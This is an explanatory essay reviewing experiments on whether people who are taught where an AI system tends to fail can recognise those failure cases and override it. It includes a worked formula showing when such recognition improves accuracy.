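# Why people who know where an AI fails miss the individual cases

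## What does it mean to know where an AI fails and still miss a case?

Many people now make decisions after seeing a suggestion from an AI system, such as a doctor who sees a predicted risk or a student who reads a chatbot's answer. These systems make more mistakes on some kinds of cases than on others. Researchers have tried telling users which kinds, hoping they will follow the system where it is strong and disregard it where it is weak. For this to work, a user has to remember the warning and also notice when it applies to a particular case. Even a user who remembers the warning can fail to notice that it applies.

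In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed people deliberately blurred road photographs taken from inside a car and asked whether each one contained a traffic light. An object-detection model gave its own answer with a confidence score and drew a box around any light it found. Before the test, participants read a card with the model's accuracy: 78% overall, 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 86% on images with none, and 62% on images with one to four.

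Suppose a participant has read the card and can repeat its warning that the model is weak when there are only a few lights. The next image shows a wide junction, grey and blurred, with one small signal on the far side. The model's output is "no traffic light". The participant sees an ordinary stretch of road, presses the button marked "Use AI Answer", and is wrong. A minute later the participant can still recite the 62%, but never recognized that this image was one of the cases the card described. The scene is hypothetical, since Mozannar and colleagues did not record what anyone was thinking at a single image, but the card, the blur and the button come from their study.

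This warning is also awkward to use because it requires participants to do the task themselves. When the model's output is "no light", they have to decide whether the image shows an empty road, where the model is right 86% of the time, or a road with a few lights, where it is right 62% of the time.

### The terms

In an AI-assisted decision, a person sees an AI's advice and then makes the final choice. Mozannar and colleagues write the case as X, the AI's advice as A = M(X), and the person's decision as H(X, A), which depends on both the case and the advice. Reliance means following the AI's answer, and override means using one's own instead.

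In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude, because a person may think little of a system and still have to depend on it. Reliance is also hard to observe. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if someone's first answer already matched the AI's, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on it. Some researchers therefore count only the cases in which people switch from their first answer to the AI's. Mozannar and colleagues instead asked participants to press a button only if the AI's answer had helped them.

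An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that returns "true" for every input on which the model's output is correct and "false" for every other input. Someone who knew this function completely would know exactly when to override the AI. Users have a rougher substitute, which the paper calls a mental model. It is also a true-or-false function, but people build it from limited experience, using only the features they can see. The AI may be using entirely different features.

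A failure region is a set of cases on which an AI errs clearly more often than it does overall. It too is a yes-or-no function over cases, with the value 1 for a case inside the region and 0 for a case outside, but it makes a weaker claim than the error boundary does. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, stress that an AI which often fails on a group of cases may still handle many of them correctly. They use two measures to decide whether a group deserves a warning:

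- coverage = errors inside the group ÷ all of the AI's errors
- error ratio = errors inside the group ÷ correct answers inside the group

On the traffic-light card, images with one to four lights have an error ratio of 38/62, or about 0.61, compared with 22/78, or about 0.28, for all images. Stringham and colleagues, who study language models, set 0.5 as the lowest ratio worth teaching. High coverage is not enough on its own. A group such as "complex problem solving" might include most of a model's errors but also many of its correct answers, so a user could do little with the warning.

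A failure description is the wording someone uses to teach users about a failure region, for instance "images taken at night". The description may not match the region, as happened in a system built by Mozannar and colleagues. Their program turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together, and defines a region as everything within a certain distance of a chosen centre. Some regions mark places to use the AI and others mark places to ignore it. A language model then describes the region in words. In their worked example, the region consisted of highways at night with no cars. The first description covered the highway, the night and the weather but did not say that there were no cars, because the captions behind it mentioned cars only where there were some. The program then searched for counterexamples, meaning images outside the region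 that resembled the description and images inside that did not. After two rounds, the description included an uncongested road.

One of the ten descriptions that the program produced for the traffic-light experiment was less successful. It amounts to city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signage, which would fit almost any photograph taken from a car. A person who has only this description can't tell whether a given image lies in the region it describes, although the computer can do this for every image.

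Recognition is the judgement, when deciding, that the present case belongs to a known failure region. A miss is treating a case inside the region as if it were outside, and a false alarm is the opposite mistake. Both are errors about whether a case belongs to the region, so a miss does not always lead to a wrong answer. For example, the traffic-light model is right on 62% of the images in its weak group. A participant who overlooks the warning and follows the model on one of the images it gets right still answers correctly.

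### Four steps from a warning to a better decision

For a failure description to improve a decision, the user has to

1. hold the description in memory,
2. judge that the present case fits it,
3. choose to override the AI, and
4. produce a better answer than the AI's.

Recognition, the second step, is difficult to study because a failure at any of the other three steps can lead to the same wrong answer.

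People can miss a case because they have forgotten one of the ways an AI fails. Stringham and colleagues sorted a set of school mathematics problems by the skill each one required and looked for groups on which a model had an error ratio of at least 0.5. They found one such group for GPT-4o and five for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. A user of the older model has five descriptions to remember, and if they forget one, they will accept wrong answers of that kind without having misjudged any case. What a user remembers can also go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who has learned over a year that a system for predicting hospital readmissions is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall but errs on elderly patients, so what the doctor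 learned is true only of the old version.

A user may also recognise the case and go along with the AI anyway. Stringham and colleagues give the example of someone who has little confidence in their own answer and defers to the model while aware that it is probably mistaken. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty, to separate two quantities mathematically. Discrimination ability is how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice, and response bias is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice whatever its quality. Two people with equal discrimination can accept quite different numbers of wrong answers because one is more inclined to accept advice. Discrimination is broader than recognising a known failure case, since a person who has never heard of the failure region can still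 identify bad advice from a low confidence score or by knowing the right answer.

Following the AI is also sometimes the better choice. A participant who would get only 55% of the few-light images right without help will do worse by overriding a model that gets 62% right. The card listed average human accuracy as 72% across all images but gave no human figure for the few-light ones.

The last step fails when the user has no better answer to give. Mozannar and colleagues ran a second experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, on which people working alone scored 52.8% and the AI, an early ChatGPT model, scored 72.9%. A participant might correctly reject the AI's answer to a statistics question and still choose a wrong one from the three remaining options. The problem is worse when the user and the AI are weak on the same cases, because recognising those cases then helps little. Inkpen,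 Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people and the AI made largely the same kinds of mistake.

If nine users in ten got through each step, only about two-thirds would get through all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66), and a final accuracy score would not show where the others dropped out. For this reason, in their experiment on taught failure patterns, Stringham and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the AI on a question, which they could decide without being able to answer it.

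### Users who never learned the pattern

A person who accepts a wrong answer may not have had a description of where the AI fails. This is a different problem from a miss, and the experiment by Inkpen and colleagues is a clear example of it.

The study used Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or stalled. The 58 participants were existing players. They received recommendations from a simulated assistant that was right on 75% of the videos, which left ten errors in every block of 40, and the researchers varied where those errors fell. For one group, the assistant made five errors on flowing vessels and five on stalled ones. For another, nine of the ten errors were on stalled vessels, which the assistant labelled as flowing, and for a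 third, nine of the ten were on flowing vessels. Players could learn where the assistant tended to fail only from their own experience with it. They first went through 40 videos with the assistant, seeing the correct answer after each decision, and then another 40 without that feedback.

Asked at the end whether they knew what types of error the assistant was making, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure. In the two groups where the errors were lopsided, 33 players also answered a question about which kind of vessel the assistant got wrong more often. Of these, 21 thought the errors were equal, 9 named the correct side and 3 the wrong one. The numbers are small, and some early participants are missing from the survey, but nine-to-one is a large imbalance to miss after 40 videos with feedback. Mozannar and colleagues found something similar in an earlier study of theirs, where participants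 wrote descriptions of the regions themselves and only half got the regions right.

Anyone who knew the assistant's error pattern in Stall Catchers could easily have applied it. When the assistant was prone to overlook stalls, it labelled 28 of the 40 videos as flowing and was wrong on 9 of them; it labelled the other 12 as stalled and was wrong on 1. A player could have taken a second look whenever the on-screen recommendation was "flowing". These players didn't know the pattern, and one sentence of instruction would have told them, whereas the participant in the traffic-light scene has already been given that kind of instruction.

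The players also rejected much of the assistant's wrong advice without knowing its error pattern. They rejected about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations when its errors were mostly on flowing vessels, and about half when they were mostly on stalled ones. Inkpen and colleagues attribute the gap to the players being better at identifying flowing vessels, which made a false report of a stall easier to dismiss. Overriding wrong advice is therefore weak evidence that someone recognized a known failure, and accepting it is weak evidence that they missed one. To establish a miss, a researcher has to confirm that the person knows the failure description and then find out whether they judged the case to fit it.

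Someone who knows the description of where an AI fails could still miss a case for three kinds of reasons. The user may be unable to see or judge the features that define the failure region, such as the number of lights in a blurred photograph. The edge of the region may be unclear, so the user cannot tell whether a case falls inside it. And because the description is general while the case is concrete, the user may know the rule and see everything relevant in the case without connecting the two.

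## How well do people match new cases to failure patterns they have been taught?

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Stringham and colleagues, who taught people where a language model does well and badly. Before and after the lessons, participants went through the same 20 questions, in a different order the second time. For each question, they said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and they wrote down their reasons. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

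The descriptions and 15 of the questions came from the earlier MMLU experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, in which teaching had not raised people's final accuracy. The descriptions covered the AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses. Stringham and colleagues added five questions that fit none of the descriptions, to see whether participants would apply what they had learned too widely. The AI was GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have since replaced, so the results show how people use such descriptions but don't show what current models get wrong.

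After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants were better at anticipating where the AI would succeed or fail. Stringham and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.88. This is a measure of effect size, and the version that fits their p-value of 0.0009 is

- d = average change in accuracy ÷ standard deviation of the changes

The standard deviation measures how much the change varied between participants. For example, if the average gain was 15 percentage points, a d of 0.88 would mean a standard deviation of about 17 points. An effect of this size is usually called large, but d does not measure how many more questions people judged correctly. Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 points and those with one gained 11, so the average participant judged between two and four more questions correctly out of 20. Accuracy after the lessons could still be as low as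 25%.

### Results by subject

Most of the improvement was in subjects that the descriptions named. The table shows the share of answers in which participants correctly predicted whether the AI would succeed or fail.

| Subject | Named in a description? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | Yes | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | Yes | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | Yes | 60% | 92% |
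| Logical fallacies | Yes | 36% | 64% |
| High school psychology | Yes | 47% | 73% |
| Public relations | Yes | 24% | 47% |
| Marketing | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| High school government and politics | Yes | 50% | 63% |
| Business ethics | No | 67% | 83% |
| High school computer science | No | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | No | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | No | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | No | 50% | 8% |
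| Moral scenarios | No | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that fit no description | – | 0% | 63% |

With each subject weighted equally, average accuracy rose from 39% to 70% on the eight named subjects and fell from 52% to 35% on the six others. These averages are rough because some subjects came up only about a dozen times in each round.

Participants did best on elementary mathematics and global facts, two subjects on which the AI was weak. It answered 60% of the mathematics questions and 42% of the global-facts questions correctly, according to the information card that Mozannar and colleagues gave their own participants. Hardly anyone anticipated the weakness in global facts before the lessons, perhaps because people expect a language model to know facts. After the lessons, participants judged 92% of the mathematics questions and 87% of the global-facts questions correctly. The remaining 8% and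 13% are the closest the experiment comes to a miss rate for failure regions that a description names explicitly. These figures may be slightly too high, since they include "uncertain" answers.

Naming a failure pattern plainly did not always help participants recognize it. One description was explicitly about public relations, but participants still judged fewer than half of the public relations questions correctly.

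### Two apparent mismatches

A moral-scenario question in MMLU describes two short scenes and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. The AI answered only 44% of these questions correctly. Before the lessons, participants predicted that it would fail on 16 of the roughly 25 moral-scenario questions they saw. After the lessons, they predicted failure on only 3.

None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios, but one taught participants that the AI tends to succeed at sociology. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people took the moral questions to be sociology. A participant might read about a quarrel between neighbours, think of it as a question about social behaviour, and recall that the AI is good at those. This participant misses the failure by applying a description of a strength to a case it doesn't cover, not by overlooking a warning, and loses a suspicion that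 was correct to begin with.

Participants came to trust the AI less on machine learning questions. They predicted success on 7 of these questions before the lessons and on 2 afterwards, and their accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. (The counts and percentages don't quite agree, but both fell steeply.) In high school statistics, predictions of success fell from 16 to 10. The likely cause is a description of mathematical and quantitative questions, which participants had learned to associate with failure. A machine learning question often contains a formula or a probability, so someone could easily put it in that group.

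The study scored this as a false alarm because trusting the AI counted as the right answer on these questions. It is less clear whether it would have harmed a real user. On the card from Mozannar and colleagues, the AI's accuracy was 43% in machine learning and 59% in high school statistics, both below its 60% in elementary mathematics. A user who distrusted this AI on machine learning because it "looked like maths" would have been sensible to do so, though the reason was poor.

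Trust rose in one subject and fell in others, which is evidence against the idea that the lessons simply made everybody more trusting or more suspicious. Some of the decline in accuracy could instead come from people who read the descriptions strictly, correctly found no match for moral scenarios or machine learning, and chose "uncertain", which the scoring counted as wrong. The published counts don't rule this out, because they give only the number of participants who made the expected prediction and don't separate those who predicted the opposite from those who became uncertain. But this explanation fits computer science badly, since no description mentioned that subject either and accuracy there didn't change.

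Stringham and colleagues offer mismatching only as a possible explanation, which they worked out afterwards from the results by subject. Their argument rests on the change in predictions, not on an analysis of participants' written reasons, which might have settled the matter.

### When no description applies

None of the descriptions fit the five added questions, and participants answered these correctly 63% of the time. On the other 37% they presumably saw a match that wasn't there, which suggests that people stretch descriptions to cover similar cases. The 63% may overstate how often they recognised that no description fit, because the correct answer was apparently "uncertain", which participants could also choose when they couldn't tell.

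These questions also strongly affect the headline result. Accuracy on them before the lessons was exactly 0%, which is not a meaningful baseline because participants hadn't yet seen any descriptions and so had no reason to judge that none applied. The five questions make up a quarter of the test, so a rise from 0% to 63% on them adds about 16 points to the average score (0.25 × 63 ≈ 16). The overall gain was between 11 and 20 points, so accuracy on the other 15 questions changed by between −6 and +6 points on average. People improved a good deal on the subjects named in the lessons, but losses elsewhere cancelled much or all of that benefit.

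The choice of participants is another reason to treat the overall figure with care. Stringham and colleagues first ran a pilot with six crowdworkers, but some gave nonsensical reasons and some assumed they could use other resources. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited from their own network of doctoral students in natural language processing and their friends. These people probably know more than most about how language models fail, and may have wanted the study to go well.

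Participants also saw the same 20 questions twice, and no comparison group answered them twice without the lessons in between, so some of the improvement could come from having more time to think. Both rounds took place in one sitting, and the whole study took at most 75 minutes, so it is unknown whether anyone would still match cases correctly a week later. The researchers did not separately test whether participants could recite the descriptions, so forgetting could account for some of the errors that look like bad matching.

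### People who can state a rule and people who can apply it

Two experiments from 2026 come close to measuring recognition alone, because they tested separately whether people could state a rule and whether they could apply it to new cases. However, both experiments were about the rule an algorithm follows, not the cases it gets wrong.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that matching is easy. Each of the 1,250 participants looked at a feed of political posts sorted by one of 25 algorithms. One algorithm sorted by likes, for example, another by toxicity, and another by how many commas a post contained relative to other punctuation. Nobody told participants the rule. They practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback after each attempt, and then made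 more predictions without feedback. They also described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two of the researchers rated each description from 0 (no real match with the true rule) to 3 (a complete match).

Participants whose description of the rule was a complete match predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, and those with a strong match predicted 90%. Those whose description was completely wrong got 55%, barely better than guessing. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people rarely had trouble applying a correct understanding. They had more trouble finding the rule, which only 133 participants (11%) did.

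There is reason to doubt that this result carries over to failure descriptions. If it did, a user who could state the description would almost never miss a case. The participants in this experiment worked out the rule from examples, and feedback led them to drop ideas they couldn't apply. One guessed that the algorithm favoured news over opinion, then dropped the idea when the practice questions didn't support it. Someone who can state a rule after this process has usually been applying it successfully for some time, whereas a user who is taught a failure description gets the words first and may never have tried them on a case.

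Participants also rarely had to judge borderline cases, because each pair combined a post that the algorithm ranked very high with one that it ranked very low. Of the 133 successful participants, 125 had an algorithm that Popowski and colleagues had classed in advance as easy to predict because it followed a single familiar idea, such as recency, and applied it much as a person would. The researchers note that predicting an algorithm's errors is a different task, which often requires knowing something about how the algorithm works internally.

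Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a weaker link between stating a pattern and applying it. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes according to whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size appeared elsewhere at random, so a coloured overlay showed which part of the line the AI was using. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

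When the overlay was exactly in the right place, 14 of 51 people described the rule correctly, and 12 of those 14 got at least 80% of the test predictions right. For another group, the researchers shifted the overlay so that only 85% of it covered the stretch that mattered. In that group, 17 of 51 people described the rule correctly, but only 8 of those 17 reached 80%. The other 9 knew that the AI responded to peaks and valleys but could not reliably predict what it would do with a given line.

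The measurements may explain part of this gap. Baer and colleagues note that a brief mention of "peaks" counted as a correct description, even if the person understood little more than that. The misplaced overlay also gave people worse information about each line, so some may have applied the right rule to the wrong stretch. The numbers are also small. The comparison is still useful because both groups had the same rule, and a modest loss of information about the individual case was enough to create a gap between knowing the rule and using it.

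In the older study by Mozannar and colleagues, the half of participants who described the AI's regions accurately also did significantly better on the task than the rest, which fits Popowski and colleagues' results. But more attentive people would probably do better at both, so this doesn't show that the descriptions helped them.

People can also recognise cases without being able to say how. In the group with the correctly placed overlay, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions, and 11 of them described the wrong rule or none at all. Two participants in Popowski and colleagues' study predicted an algorithm almost perfectly by ranking posts of certain ages lower, although the algorithm actually counted first-person pronouns. Their rule happened to work on the posts in the study and could fail on others. Han (2026), in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in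 Human-AI Collaboration*, reports that people's understanding of a speech-translation system improved with practice, mainly because they picked up on surface-level signs of error. A user who relies on such signs may catch many bad translations without knowing any description of where the system fails, but has few clues when a wrong translation reads well.

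## How much would better recognition improve decisions?

Recognising that a case falls in a failure region helps a user only if their own judgement is better than the AI's there. If they wrongly place a case in the region, they usually lose accuracy, because the AI tends to be more accurate than they are outside it. A short formula combines these effects and shows how good recognition has to be before it is worth acting on.

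### The gain over always following the AI

Imagine a user who follows the AI except when a case seems to belong to the failure region, and then decides alone. The result depends on these quantities:

- p = the region's share of all cases
- h = the share of cases inside the region that the user recognises (so the miss rate is 1 − h)
- f = the false-alarm rate, or the share of cases outside the region that the user takes to be inside it
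- a_in and a_out = the AI's accuracy inside and outside the region
- u_in and u_out = the user's unaided accuracy inside and outside the region

Someone who always follows the AI has an accuracy of p × a_in + (1 − p) × a_out. The user who tries to recognise the region has an accuracy of h × u_in + (1 − h) × a_in inside it and f × u_out + (1 − f) × a_out outside it. Weighting these two by p and 1 − p, and subtracting the accuracy of always following the AI, leaves

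- gain = p × h × (u_in − a_in) − (1 − p) × f × (a_out − u_out)

Suppose that 10% of cases fall in the region where the AI often fails, that the AI is right on 40% of cases inside it and 95% outside, and that the user alone is right 75% of the time everywhere. In 1,000 cases, the AI gets 40 right inside the region and 855 outside, for an accuracy of 89.5%. With perfect recognition, the user takes over all 100 cases in the region and gets 75 of them right. Accuracy rises by only 3.5 points, to 93%, but the number of errors falls by a third, from 105 to 70.

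Suppose the user recognises 60% of the cases in the region and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. On the 60 recognised cases, the user gets 45 right where the AI would have got 24, a gain of 21. But the user also decides 90 cases outside the region themselves and gets 67.5 right on average where the AI would have got 85.5, a loss of 18. The net gain is 3 in 1,000, and the team scores 89.8%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 15%, the loss grows to 27 and the team scores 88.9%, which is worse than the AI alone.

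These figures assume that neither recognition nor the user's own accuracy depends on whether the AI is right in a particular case. Real users may do better. A user might recognise 80% of the region's cases where the AI is wrong, because the answer looks odd, and only 30% of those where it is right. The user still recognises 60% of the region's cases overall, but the gain inside the region rises from 21 correct answers to 33. Users can also do worse if the AI's wrong answers are especially convincing. A user who recognises 50% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 75% of those where it is right gains only 15 correct answers, fewer than the 18 lost to false alarms.

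### False alarms and rare regions

The user does better than the AI alone only if the gain is above zero, which means that

- h/f > (1 − p) × (a_out − u_out) ÷ (p × (u_in − a_in))

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.18 ÷ 0.035, or about 5.1, so the user has to be more than five times as likely to judge that a case is in the region when it is as when it isn't. Overriding the AI can improve overall accuracy even if more than half of the overrides are false alarms, as in the example with 60 correct recognitions and 90 false alarms, because each correct recognition gains 35 points of accuracy and each false alarm loses only 20.

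The ratio rises steeply as the region becomes rarer. The table keeps the same accuracies and changes only the region's share of cases.

| Region's share of cases | Gain with perfect recognition | Break-even h/f | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate if h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.5 points | 1.3 | 45% |
| 10% | 3.5 points | 5.1 | 11.7% |
| 5% | 1.75 points | 10.9 | 5.5% |
| 2% | 0.7 points | 28 | 2.1% |
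| 1% | 0.35 points | 57 | 1.1% |

If a failure region contains one case in a hundred, a user has 99 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to recognise the region. A user who wrongly suspects only 2% of the other cases will lose more correct answers than they gain, even if they catch most of the cases in the region. In the experiment by Stringham and colleagues, participants apparently saw a match on 37% of answers to questions that fit no description. Some of those matches were probably to descriptions of the AI's strengths, which wouldn't lead to an override, but 37% is far above any false-alarm rate that would leave a user better off when the failure region is rare.

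Rare regions are probably also harder to notice. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one. A 40% miss rate corresponds to h = 0.6 in the worked example. These findings come from people looking for objects, not applying a warning about an AI, so they are only a reason to expect that people would also miss more cases when a failure region is rare.

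False alarms also tend to fall when targets are rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the usual explanation, that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. This caution could make a human-AI team more accurate. If h fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and f from 0.10 to 0.04 in the worked example, the user would miss more of the region, but the gain would increase from 0.3 to 0.7 points.

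For the same reason, training that makes people catch more rare cases can lower their accuracy. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses, and the only one that increased the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and observers received feedback. This also produced more false alarms. A change from h = 0.6 and f = 0.10 to h = 0.8 and f = 0.20 would turn the small gain in the example into a loss of 0.8 points. Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but someone who screens luggage or X-rays may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

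### When the person is no better than the AI

Recognizing an AI's weak cases doesn't improve decisions if u_in is no higher than a_in, and those cases are often hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. The tasks included science questions, fact-finding, reading long texts and judging whether another AI was behaving suspiciously. The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and individual people answered 43.5% correctly.

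The researchers also identified the questions on which the model was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of each dataset. These are a failure region, since the model's accuracy on them was only 37.7%. But individual people scored 28.4% on the same questions. A user who recognised every one of them and answered alone would have done slightly worse than one who followed the model, or at best about the same, since the researchers found no reliable statistical difference between people and the model. The participants were not experts, and experts might have done much better on the science questions.

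People and the model got different questions right. If someone had always known whether to take the person's answer or the model's, accuracy on these low-confidence questions would have been 49.7%. But that requires knowing who is right on each question, not just that the model is weak on questions of this kind. Across the whole test, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. A program that chose between the two answers using the person's and the model's stated confidence reached 69.3% at best, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was too small to distinguish from chance. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over.

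### Telling users which cases to decide alone

In several experiments, the cases in a failure region were marked for users, so they did not have to recognise them. If recognition were the only difficulty, these users should do nearly as well as the formula allows.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a system that withholds its answer when it is likely to be wrong. They asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. An AI scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score. They also hid some correct scores, about 11% of all those hidden, to imitate an imperfect detector. In place of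 a hidden score, clinicians read that the model "defers to you".

On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without any AI, 50% when they saw its scores, and 55% when the system hid the scores. If they had gone back to deciding as they did without the AI, hiding the scores would have recovered all 12 lost points, but it recovered only 5. The remaining 7-point shortfall was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. With the scores hidden, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Unnecessary treatments returned to their original level.

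Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other two conditions. In either case, u_in is not a fixed property of the person, because someone who decides alone after the AI defers may do worse than someone who never had an AI. An earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), also found that telling people the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy.

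### Warnings on each affected case

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) left the AI's answer visible and added a warning. They recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded 16 who failed an attention check or scored extremely low. Each person did one of three tasks, without AI, with AI, or with AI and warnings. They scripted the AI's answers, so the results don't depend on how good any real system was.

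Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73.3%, although participants read that it was 90%. Those in the warning condition saw a message on each of the ten weak cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so they didn't have to remember a description or decide whether it applied.

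| Task | Group with 40% AI accuracy | Group with 20% AI accuracy | Result with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hotel review genuine or fake? | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | Better overall than people without AI, but no significant gain in either weak group |
| What does a satellite image show? | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference overall or in either weak group |
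| Which species is this bird? | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | Better overall than people without AI, and better on woodpeckers than people with AI but no warnings |

The woodpecker task is the clearest case in which recognition improved decisions. People without AI could tell the two species apart fairly well. People who saw the AI's answer did significantly worse, and those who also saw the warning recovered. They could already give a better answer, and the warning prompted them to do so. In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time without help and already corrected many of the AI's mistakes without a warning, so a warning had little room to improve their decisions.

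The hotel reviews are more puzzling. People without AI were right on only 56% of them, so deciding alone was a weak alternative. But each review was either genuine or fake, so a participant could have used the warning without any skill at judging reviews. If the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every case with a warning and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants with warnings scored below the 73.3% they would have got by always following the AI. Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings weren't actionable enough, and that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

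Practice may help. In the review task, people with warnings started at roughly the same accuracy as people who had the AI without warnings, and improved by about 0.6 points per case. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the idea that users need time to work out what to do with a warning.

Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the overall improvement to the 20 ordinary cases, where people with warnings seemed to rely on the AI more. If a system flags the cases where it is weak, its answers on the other cases become more trustworthy. In the formula, the warnings would lower f as well as raise h. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on woodpeckers. On ordinary cases, people with AI did better than people without it in all three tasks, but the researchers report no significant difference between those with warnings and those without.

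The experiment also made the weak groups unusually common. They made up a third of all cases, so recognising them could improve decisions much more than recognising a failure that affects one case in fifty.

### Lessons, recommendations and both

Mozannar and colleagues ran experiments with traffic lights and exam questions, using two real AI systems that newer ones have long since surpassed. They compared onboarding, which leaves users to recognize the cases themselves, with recommendations shown on screen during the test. All participants first read the card with the AI's accuracy figures.

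In each onboarding lesson, participants answered an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the wider region the example came from. The lesson included a description of the region, the accuracy of people and the AI there, more examples to browse, and advice to use or ignore the AI. Participants later repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The on-screen recommendations gave the same kind of advice whenever a test case fell inside one of the regions. About 50 people took part in each condition, and each test had 20 images or 15 questions.

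| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points over having the AI without lessons, the only significant improvement (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). The gain may have come from practice and feedback rather than from learning to recognise the regions, since some of the descriptions were so general that they would have been hard to apply. Another group practised in a similar way with regions from a different program and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that their own regions made the difference, because this group did not improve significantly over people without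 lessons. But they didn't test the two forms of onboarding against each other, and the 2.2-point gap between them could easily be chance, since each average has a standard error of 1.3 or 1.4.

The recommendations identified the relevant cases automatically, so they should have done at least as well as the onboarding lessons if recognition had been the main thing missing. On the traffic lights, recommendations alone produced a gain of 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and adding them to onboarding gave a lower score than onboarding alone. Participants given both pressed the "Use AI Answer" button on 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% after onboarding alone and 21.4% with recommendations alone, but their answers were no more accurate than after onboarding alone.

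On the exam questions, recommendations alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points and added 6 seconds per question. The drop was not significant after correction (p = 0.10), so it may not be real, but there was no sign of a benefit. Participants had read in the instructions that the recommendations could be wrong. Each recommendation applied to a whole region, so it could be bad advice on a particular question.

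The formula suggests that better recognition could have gained little on the exam questions. The card gave average human accuracy as 50%, and the AI scored below that in only three of the 14 subjects (machine learning, moral scenarios and global facts), by six to eight points. If people were right half the time in every subject, taking over all the questions in those three would have raised the AI's overall score by about 1.5 points, less than the standard error of most of the human averages in the experiment. This is a rough estimate, because people's accuracy surely varied between subjects. Mozannar and colleagues similarly attribute the lack of improvement to the wide gap between people and the AI. They add that the AI sometimes expressed uncertainty in its written explanations, which may already have warned people about some wrong answers.

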